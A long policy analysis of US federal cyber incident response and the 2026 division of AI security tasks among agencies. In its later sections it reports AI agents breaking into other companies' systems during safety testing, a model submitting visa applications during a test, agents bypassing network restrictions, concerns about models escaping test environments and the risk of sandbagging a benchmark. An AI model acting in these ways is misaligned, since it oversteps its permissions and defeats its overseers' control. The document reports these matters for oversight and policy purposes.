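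CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Bridget Bean, Madhu Gottumukkala and, since February 2026, Nick Andersen have led it in turn on an acting basis. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew after months without a vote. The second, Michael LoSapio, is chief information security officer at the data company Palantir. At his hearing on November 19, he called CISA "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system," which is much like what Tom Kellermann had wanted ten years earlier. LoSapio would not say that the agency needed a larger budget, but he promised to look for gaps and ask for more money if he found a need.

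LoSapio also denied at the hearing that the Capitol came under attack on January 6, 2021. Democrat Ron Wyden and Republican Thom Tillis then planned holds on his nomination, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A hold makes a vote slower to arrange without defeating the nominee, but the Senate has only a few weeks left before control changes.

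### The offices named in PPD-41

PPD-41 names a unit through which each of the three lead agencies should act. All three units existed in 2016, but only one appears to still operate under its old name.

The FBI's joint task force for cyber investigations rests on a presidential directive. Homeland Security's center had a stronger basis because Congress wrote it into law in 2014. CISA later absorbed the center and largely stopped using its name, but the center's duties remain in law and CISA performs them.

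ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center has fared worst. President Obama created it in 2015 with a memorandum, *Establishment of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to cut her office by nearly half. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan uses the word "descoping" for the center and estimates savings of $10 million a year. ABC News reported that the plan would dissolve the center and move its functions to two other parts of ODNI (*Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*, carried by 6abc).

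Gabbard's office called the center redundant because analysts on the National Intelligence Council, one of the two offices taking over its work, already followed cyber threats. It added that "numerous entities" in the executive branch coordinated cyber issues. The first point has some merit, since having two teams read the same reports may be wasteful. The second is weaker, because the number of agencies involved was the reason to have a center that combined their intelligence.

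The center also provided services that an analyst's report would not replace. According to *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the center negotiated one contract that gave all federal agencies access to commercial threat intelligence, so they didn't each have to buy it. It also arranged monthly classified briefings for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The article predicted that these programs would shrink or end.

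ODNI still leads intelligence support under PPD-41, but it no longer has a dedicated center for that work. It also lacked one before 2015, which Monaco had criticized.

### Where companies met the government

Regular meetings with industry depended on the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which Homeland Security set up in 2006 so that companies in each sector could discuss threats with the agencies responsible for their sector. The meetings were exempt from federal transparency rules, so a water company could describe a weakness without attackers reading about it in public minutes. The department renewed the council's charter from time to time, as in CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023).

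The department ended the council in March 2025, with little explanation beyond saying it was not flexible enough for modern threats. According to Smart Cities Dive, industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government as a result. The FBI and CISA had lost a private forum where they could prepare for attacks, though they could still call a company during one.

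About 16 months later, a notice published on July 1, 2026 announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR-CI). It has councils for particular sectors, cross-sector problems, industries and regions. CISA runs it and approves its members. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* cites a source who said the new Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wanted to repair relations with companies that felt abandoned.

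The software trade group BSA welcomed the new councils. Others noticed that the councils lacked the old council's liability protections and would end after two years unless the department renewed them. Errol Weiss, security chief of a group that health companies use to share threat information, said industry leaders had counted on those protections to talk candidly. The loss of those protections is more serious because the 2015 sharing act is also close to expiring, which could soon leave companies without either.

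### The Cyber Safety Review Board

When a UCG dissolves, the agencies that took part review their own performance. President Biden added a broader kind of review in a May 2021 executive order that directed Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board. People often compared it with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Under the order, the department had to convene the cyber board after any significant incident that led to a UCG, and could do so at other times.

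The Cyber Safety Review Board had less independence and power than the crash investigators it was compared with. The National Transportation Safety Board is an independent agency with permanent staff and the power to demand evidence. A Homeland Security official chaired the cyber board, whose members had other jobs in federal agencies such as the FBI, NSA and CISA or in private companies. The board could not issue subpoenas, and some members worked for agencies whose conduct it might have to judge. Biden's order told it to begin with SolarWinds, but it never carried out that review. It first studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, and then a group of young extortionists called Lapsus$.

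Its best work concerned a 2023 breach at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that let them forge proof of identity, to break into the email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate." It found that the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, and had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. Two months later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. The board's criticism of one of the government's largest suppliers was unusually blunt, and none of PPD-41's lead agencies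 had the job of producing it. But the board relied on Microsoft to answer questions voluntarily, and a less cooperative company could have refused.

The board had barely started its next review, of Salt Typhoon, when the acting Homeland Security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees on January 20, 2025. He said he wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first. The department does not appear to have appointed a new board since, and no report on Salt Typhoon has followed.

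An inquiry might have settled some of the disagreement over whether the hackers were still in the phone networks, or at least found out why the agencies disagreed. It might also have failed, because the phone companies faced lawsuits and had reasons to say little. GAO can still examine how agencies respond, and it answers to Congress, so a cabinet secretary cannot dismiss it. But GAO mostly audits the government and is less suited to explaining how a private company lost a key.

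### Did the legal basis decide what survived?

| Support | What it rested on | Position in early December 2026 | Did that basis explain the outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 sharing act | Statute with an end date | In force until December 11 | Yes. A permanent law would not have lapsed |
| CIRCIA reporting | Statute that needs an agency rule | Not yet binding on companies | Partly. Congress set a deadline, and CISA missed it |
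| CISA's staff and leadership | Statute for the agency, yearly budgets for its staff | Hiring after losing about a third of its staff | Yes. The law protected the agency but not its size |
| FBI joint task force | Presidential directive | Appears to continue | No. Any president could have ended it |
| Homeland Security's center | Statute | Absorbed into CISA | Yes, for its duties |
| ODNI's cyber center | Presidential memorandum | Dissolved, with its work moved | Partly |
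| Advisory council | Department charter | Replaced, with weaker protections | Yes. One secretary could end it |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order and department appointments | No known members | Yes. Its members served at the department's discretion |

Statutes protected duties better than they protected the people who carried them out, but even that protection had limits. Gabbard's plan also dissolved two centers that Congress had established in law, one for foreign influence operations and one for weapons proliferation and biological threats. If Congress had written the cyber center into law too, as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had recommended, it would have had stronger grounds to object but might still have lost the center.

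Politics explains some outcomes that the legal basis does not. The dispute over federal contacts with social media companies contributed to CISA's cuts and blocked a long renewal of the sharing act, even though that act is about hacking. ODNI also used the dispute to justify closing the foreign influence center. The FBI's task force had a weaker legal basis than any of these, but it had no comparable part in the dispute.

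Congress could fix some of the weaknesses fairly simply by making the sharing act permanent and establishing a review board in statute. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to write the Cyber Safety Review Board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. It is harder to legislate the habit of confiding in federal officials. Companies spoke freely in the old advisory council partly out of habit, after nearly two decades of meetings, while the new councils have existed for five months.

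## Which agencies were given which AI security tasks?

In June 2026, President Trump gave new AI work to CISA, which was short of staff, and ODNI, whose cyber center was being phased out. He assigned it through an executive order on June 2 and a national security memorandum on June 5, which also gave tasks to Treasury, NSA, the Energy Department and others. Two earlier documents had already divided some of this work differently.

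### The 2024 memorandum and the 2025 plan

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, signed in October 2024, divided the testing of frontier models among agencies by type of risk. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was the developers' main contact for voluntary testing. NSA was to run classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. This division lasted less than two years. Trump's June 5 memorandum "rescinds and replaces" Biden's, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

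Trump's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, had a short passage on incident response. It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses CAISI, work with industry to add AI to response teams' standards and tools. CISA was to revise the playbooks that civilian agencies follow after an attack, so that the agencies' security chiefs would consult AI officials. The Pentagon, Homeland Security and ODNI were to encourage sharing information about flaws in AI systems.

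These recommendations covered preparation, and none put an agency in charge of a response. Just Security, a law and policy journal, judged that the plan's effect would depend on implementation. The clearest result so far is a set of practices for AI incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, 15 months after the plan. It is unclear whether CISA rewrote its playbooks.

### The order's defensive tasks

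Most of the current assignments come from Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Trump first addressed the defense of computers against hackers who have AI, giving the Pentagon and the committee that oversees classified and military networks 30 days to prioritize defending their own systems.

CISA had the same 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance for civilian agencies. It had to consult the White House budget office, the national security adviser and the National Cyber Director. The guidance was also meant to expand federal programs that offer AI-enabled defensive tools, and to help state and local governments and infrastructure operators get such tools. Trump gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. "Where appropriate," the help could include access to the most capable hacking models.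 CISA does not own them, so it would need the developers to agree.

Two agencies had smaller tasks. The budget office had to look for existing grants that could fund AI tools for detecting software flaws, and the Office of Personnel Management had to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists.

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. This adds to the FBI's work without changing its role. Prosecution would be less useful if an AI agent broke into a company without anyone intending it, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

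### Treasury's clearinghouse

The order gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join.

Part of the problem is duplication. Suppose three AI companies and two banks scan the same free software and find the same flaw. The volunteers who maintain it receive five reports and have to work out that all five describe the same flaw. Meanwhile, nobody may have scanned the software that runs a water plant. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps decide which to fix first and how to distribute the fixes.

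CISA would have been the obvious agency to run this work. It already funds the public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifying number, and NIST keeps a related database. Treasury has experience with bank security, but Horizon found that it had not been a leader on AI policy before Anthropic announced Mythos, and that there was little public information about which of its offices would do the new work. Treasury probably got the assignment more because of Secretary Bessent's prominence after that announcement than because of the department's experience. If so, a less interested secretary could easily let the work lapse.

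The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 12 days after the deadline. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described it as a formal way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share what they learn about vulnerabilities. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration did not specify which agency would oversee daily operations, how it would protect the reports, or how the program would work with what CISA already had. The lack of detail about protecting the reports is worrying because a foreign intelligence service would want to steal a list of unfixed flaws in American infrastructure.

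Gold Eagle cannot force companies to fix security flaws. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the program could help organizations decide which flaws to address first. That help would still be useful because finding flaws is now easier than fixing them.

### How a model becomes "covered"

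The order's other main task was to create a process for frontier models that are unusually good at hacking. Trump gave this task jointly to Treasury, NSA and CISA, with a 60-day deadline. They had to consult NIST, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who acted here for the White House chief of staff.

The process has several steps:

1. The three agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They also set the score or other threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
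2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
3. The director of NSA makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
4. The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

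The whole process is voluntary for developers. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the public release. A developer that planned to give its model to a group of banks on October 31 could give it to the government on October 1, and the order sets no minimum time between the banks' access and the public's.

It also doesn't assign anyone to decide what happens if the government dislikes what it finds. NSA decides whether a model is covered, but coverage has no fixed consequence. PPD-41 at least gives each kind of work one lead agency. Here three agencies share the design, another official's advice is required at nearly every step, and the developer formally decides whether to release the model, which is the decision that matters most to it.

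Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or advance approval for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority to require a license, but they keep any power they have under other laws.

### The unpublished framework

On August 4, three days after the deadline, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the voluntary framework. The framework may not have been final, because companies went to the White House that same day to review what *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the current draft. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish it.

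Most of what is known about the framework's terms comes from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), which relied on a person familiar with the briefing and on other news reports. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Developers were told to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments where the government logs access in detail, and even the developer's employees may have limited use of them.

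Under the reported terms, a mixed group of administration officials conducts the review, rather than one agency. A developer that disagreed with the result might not know whom to argue with. PPD-41 was meant to answer a similar question about whom to call. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those include the leading Chinese models, which worry US officials the most. The omission is understandable, because an American agency can hardly expect a Chinese company to volunteer a model for inspection, but it means the process covers only part of the danger.

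There are good reasons to classify the benchmark itself. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials. The reasons for keeping the procedure secret too are less clear. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covered was uncertain.

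### The memorandum of June 5

The executive order is mostly about protecting the country from AI-enabled hacking. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, though several of its tasks concern security.

NSA has the largest share of these tasks. It had 120 days to form partnerships with companies willing to accept help protecting their most advanced AI, including from distillation. It was to do this through its AI Security Center, together with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies may share intelligence about threats with a developer, attack its systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses, help vet its employees, and improve the security of its data centers. In PPD-41's terms, this work combines intelligence support and asset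 response, but CISA, which usually leads asset response, has no part in it.

NSA, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence also had to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks in national security agencies, with Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury contributing. They had to give the White House a second document, on standard methods for testing the AI that those agencies use. The National Cyber Director and the science adviser were to review both before publication.

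The Director of National Intelligence leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI, a natural extension of the office's job. The Secretary of State is to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The Energy Department is to apply AI to national security through its Genesis Mission, a program for AI in science. The department also helps plan secure computing facilities and a range for testing AI in national security work.

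Trump gave the Commerce Department no tasks in NSPM-11, and none of the 15 officials he addressed it to is from Commerce. A classified annex was due by early September, so agencies may have further duties that are not public.

### Should NSA or a civilian agency do the testing?

Under Biden's memorandum, NSA tested AI models for hacking risks while Commerce dealt with the companies. The June order shifts the main role from Commerce to NSA, which helps build the benchmark and whose director applies it. Commerce's CAISI had already evaluated models for hacking and biological risks under agreements with developers, but it is involved only because the order requires consultation with NIST, its parent agency.

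CAISI's position worsened further that month. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security.

The main argument for having NSA test AI models is its expertise. Its hackers know which steps in an attack are difficult, both from their own operations and from watching foreign ones. A tester without that knowledge might be alarmed by a model that solves textbook exercises, or might miss one that has learned something rare. NSA can also use classified information in the tests. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

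OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations and CAISI to have a more central role. Developers have an interest in this arrangement because they already know CAISI and it has no power over them. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, cited accountability. She told Nolan's readers that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned."

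NSA also has conflicts of interest. It uses software flaws to spy, so a model that finds many of them is both a threat to American networks and a valuable tool for the agency. NSPM-11 makes this conflict worse by directing national security agencies, including NSA, to adopt the most advanced models without delay. NSA is also part of the Pentagon, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Anthropic has reason to wonder whether its models will be judged impartially, and its competitors may too if they ever get into a dispute with the Pentagon.

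The competence argument is convincing for hacking but not for other dangers. NSA has no special knowledge of biology, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's definition of a covered frontier model. CAISI has done some work on such dangers, and Energy's national laboratories have the scientists and classified facilities to do more.

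A civilian agency is easier to question only if it can publish what it finds, and Cairncross's instruction took much of that advantage away from CAISI, which weakens the accountability argument. It might be better for NSA to supply the hacking tests and for a civilian agency to deal with developers and explain the decisions, roughly as Biden's memorandum provided. NSA's center and CAISI reportedly already cooperate on evaluations, so the technical side would not be new.

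CAISI has since recovered somewhat. Commerce renamed it CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* again describes it as industry's primary government contact for testing commercial systems. NIST also announced that the center is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift," the extra ability AI gives its users. But the director of NSA still decides which models are covered. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape the closed environments where developers examine them (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

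### Commerce's control over a particular model

Commerce had almost no role in either document, yet it took the strongest action against a frontier model. On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 (the public version) and Mythos 5. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew the models from public use altogether.

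Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Export controls can apply even when a foreigner gains access to technology inside the United States. Because an online model has users of many nationalities, restricting foreigners' access can end up restricting access for everyone.

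Commerce lifted the controls about three weeks later. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security problems and addressing them. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global (2026)). He may well be right about the law. But the administration had just asked three other agencies to design a careful process for deciding how to handle such models, in consultation with half a dozen offices. Commerce acted without needing any of them to agree.

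The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this episode made the framework voluntary in name only. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The center is liberal and often criticizes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described a "de facto licensing regime."

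Their description seems fair for June and July, though it does not show that every later release needed approval. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose access to its customers overnight, and a company in that position would take a request seriously. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreign users chaotic and suggested it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

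### The assignments compared

This table leaves out the smaller tasks on grants, hiring and military procurement. "Order" means the executive order of June 2.

| Task | Lead | Consulted or contributing | Legal basis | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directives and guidance for civilian systems | CISA | Budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | Order, section 2(c) | Unclear |
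| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | Order, section 2(d) | Gold Eagle, announced July 14 |
| Classified benchmark and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST | Order, section 3 | Framework finished in August but not published |
| Deciding which models are covered | Director of NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, Pentagon | Order, section 3(a) | No public list |
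| Prosecuting AI-enabled hacking | Attorney general | None named | Order, section 4 | Continuing duty |
| Helping developers protect their AI | Pentagon, Energy, ODNI and NSA | Science adviser | NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Unclear |
| Intelligence on foreign AI | ODNI | Intelligence agencies | NSPM-11, section 4(e) | Continuing duty |
| AI risk strategy for national security agencies | ODNI, Pentagon and NSA | Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury | NSPM-11, section 5(e) | Unclear |
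| Restricting foreign access to a model | Commerce | None required, according to Kessler | Export Control Reform Act | Imposed June 12, lifted about three weeks later |
| Leading the response to an AI incident | Nobody | Nobody | None | None |

All of NSPM-11's deadlines had passed by early October. Much of the work is classified or internal, so an "unclear" entry does not mean that the agency missed its deadline.

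CISA's role may be smaller in practice than the table suggests. It leads or advises on most of the order's tasks, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found in November that officials were leaving CISA out when they discussed the new task force in public. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, the agency those operators know.

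### The response that nobody leads

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analyzing, fixing and recovering from a loss of performance or data in an AI system, whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. The term does not appear anywhere else in the public text, so no agency is publicly assigned the task. Trump may have assigned it in the classified annex, or the definition may be left over from a clause removed from a draft.

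Even if an agency had this task, the definition would miss some of the most worrying cases. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models broke into another company's systems during safety testing. These models attacked the wrong target with no loss of performance, so the definition would not cover them.

The October 20 guidance comes closer to these cases. NSA's center, whose name now also includes "Super Intelligence", issued it with CAISI, CISA and others. In its announcement, NSA (2026) defined a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant real-world actions that their user did not intend. Its examples are agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data where it should not be, or exploit a flaw to enter a system. The guidance offers ten practices to help organizations plan for, recognize, contain and report such incidents.

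Organizations that train and test models are not required to follow this advice. In the announcement, NSA did not name an agency to lead the government's side of a response.

PPD-41 fills part of this gap by default. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's network is a cyber incident, and so is the theft of a model from a developer's servers, so the FBI, CISA and ODNI would have their usual roles in both cases. But neither PPD-41 nor the 2026 documents say which agency should ask a developer to shut down an agent, or who should judge whether it is safe to turn back on.

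## Did the National Cyber Director coordinate the government's response to AI in 2026?

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, only partly coordinated the government's response to AI in 2026, and his role shrank as the year went on. He helped shape the response to AI-enabled hacking in the spring and summer, but other people made or reversed the main decisions. In October President Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to someone else, and in November Cairncross left. The year is a fair test of the office because Congress created it for cyber problems that no single department can handle, and models that can hack banks, hospitals and military networks are such a problem.

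### From Mythos to the June order

In April Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. Some federal agencies had access, but CISA did not, even though it warns hospitals and utilities about new threats. Anthropic decided who could use the model, so Cairncross could not simply have ordered the company to include CISA. He could have tried to bring the two together, which is much of what a coordinator does, but it is not publicly known whether he did.

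Frazier noted that some cyber experts thought the alarm over Mythos and a comparable OpenAI model was premature, while several members of the administration, particularly Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted the government to act. Their main product was a draft executive order on cyber defense and testing powerful models before release, but Trump called off the signing in May, hours before the ceremony.

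David Sacks, formerly Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, reportedly talked him out of the order and claimed to speak for the industry. Sacks argued that AI companies were already cooperating, since Anthropic was working with parts of the government on Mythos and the leading developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models. He also warned that the order could slow American companies while they were only narrowly ahead of China. The first argument was accurate, but it weakens the second, because if companies were already voluntarily doing most of what the order would ask of them, it was unlikely to slow them down much.

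Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew beforehand that Trump would postpone the signing. An industry representative told Politico that the whole process was "a mess."

On June 2, Trump signed the order after all. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published eleven days earlier, so Sacks had delayed the order but changed little in it. The signing surprised even close observers. Frazier's article, published that same afternoon, still described the order as on hold. His criticism of the process holds up, but he judged Cairncross's office when its main AI project seemed to have failed.

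### Who shaped the order?

The best evidence is the signed text, which the Federal Register (2026) scheduled for publication on June 5. Trump gave Bessent's Treasury Department a leading role, while agencies mostly just had to consult Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. For the work on frontier models, Cairncross stood in for Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff. The text involved him in nearly everything but did not put him in charge of any of the main tasks.

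It's harder to tell how much of the order his office wrote. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported that it "played a role." Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, credited Cairncross with helping the administration rethink its AI security agenda after the new models appeared. Cameron and Volz (2026), in *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down*, reported that he had a major role in the administration's internal discussions of AI safety risks. These reports are consistent with his office having done much of the drafting, but none of the reporters says that it did. Whoever drafted the order had no say in whether Trump signed it.

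Almost everything publicly known about motives comes from unnamed sources. Politico, which Frazier cites, reported that Bessent pushed for an order partly because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. It also reported that several officials and people in the industry doubted Cairncross had the expertise to lead on such a technical issue. They may have been right, but people who criticize a colleague anonymously are often his rivals. Other sources expected Cairncross to lead the administration's next steps after the May postponement. If he did, he may deserve some credit for the June signing.

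In written answers to senators before his confirmation in 2025, Cairncross said he wanted "robust information exchange" between the government and companies, and promised to look for barriers to it and remove them through "trusted partnerships." Frazier found his reported reluctance over the order hard to reconcile with those answers. They are easier to reconcile than Frazier suggests, because an official can want companies to share what they know about hackers without wanting the government to examine their models before release. The June order included both information sharing and model examination, on a voluntary basis.

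Less is known about Wiles. Colleagues saw Cairncross as close to her, according to Cameron and Volz, and the order let him act in her name. Both suggest that some of his influence came from her rather than his own office.

### The summer of 2026

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June without an interagency review, and Cairncross became involved afterwards. *Trump's national cyber director is stepping down* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that he held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer.

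This episode is probably a better test of coordination than the order was. Commerce's decision affected trade, the defense of American networks and the government's relations with a company whose help it needed, so Commerce had reason to consult several agencies. But the law that created Cairncross's post did not require it to consult him.

Cairncross still had some influence. He told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, although he had no authority over the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. His instruction shows that an agency may do what the director asks if it believes the White House supports him.

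His office was also fairly small for the work it had. Trump's budget proposal kept it at 85 full-time employees, but with $3 million less. Besides dealing with AI, they had to oversee the national cyber strategy that the White House released in March, a seven-page document that left most of the details for later. The office then lost some of its expertise when Thomas Lind, its head of policy, left in June. He joined OpenAI in October.

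### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. *The Jerusalem Post*'s "Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments" quotes parts of the accord. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord asks each to have an outside evaluator assess its models. It leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and has called it "morally binding."

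Five days later he announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force because he wants people to use "super intelligence" as the name for AI. Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in August, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, the other leaders are:

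- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

Carter (2026) writes in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. The group was to report to Trump and Wiles, and to consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

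Trump did not make the National Cyber Director one of the task force's four leaders. He also left out the director of CISA, though he included the federal government's personnel chief. Hacking was the danger that had occupied the White House since April, but these choices make more sense if Trump saw the task force as a body for general AI policy, where jobs, consumers and the military matter as much as hacking.

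The task force's founding text is a post on Trump's social media site. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted a formal charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. The text of PPD-41 is public, but the White House does not appear to have published the charter, so outsiders cannot check whether the task force can settle disputes between agencies or what happens when an agency ignores it.

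Most of what is known about the first meeting comes from *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Adopting the charter gave the task force 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability." They did not discuss new laws or rules.

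The members also divided some of the work. Clayton and Cairncross were to jointly run a group on the accord. Michael was to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems.

Michael's assignment could add to the confusion that companies already face when they report cyberattacks. If hackers stole a developer's model, the developer might soon be reporting the theft to CISA, the FBI and Michael. Michael, who would collect the AI reports, was a Pentagon official, and his department was in a legal dispute with one of the main developers.

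The task force has already dealt with one incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The four leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action." The warning was useful because no agency had clear responsibility for such incidents. But the leaders did not say how quickly a company must report or what would happen if it did not, and the accord is voluntary.

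Since October, the task force's most visible work has been Clayton's public appearances. The task force does not appear to have published the risk report or the terms of the reporting system. Neither is late, because the 120-day deadline is more than two months away.

### Cairncross's departure

After Trump chose Clayton to coordinate AI policy, Cairncross seemed increasingly left out of the discussions, according to Cameron and Volz. After the November outages, Clayton spoke for the administration in Congress and on television, while Cairncross made no public appearances.

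The White House said on November 19 that he was stepping down. Accounts of the reason conflict:

- Isenstadt and Curi's first report cited two sources who said he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving early so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. They described the departure as amicable.
- Two White House officials told the same outlet, Axios, that Stephen Miller, who had replaced Wiles as chief of staff, pushed him out. One of them said he "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job."
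- A Fox Business reporter, citing a source close to the White House, said Trump had fired him. This and the previous account appear in Hanson (2026), in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*.
- Geller reported that he had once been a close ally of the president but had lost favor by clashing with other officials over AI security.

Some of these explanations are compatible. Miller may have wanted Cairncross gone, and Cairncross may also have been ready to leave. The Senate timing is a plausible reason for leaving in November, but it would apply to any official Trump expected to replace, so it doesn't explain why Trump expected to replace Cairncross.

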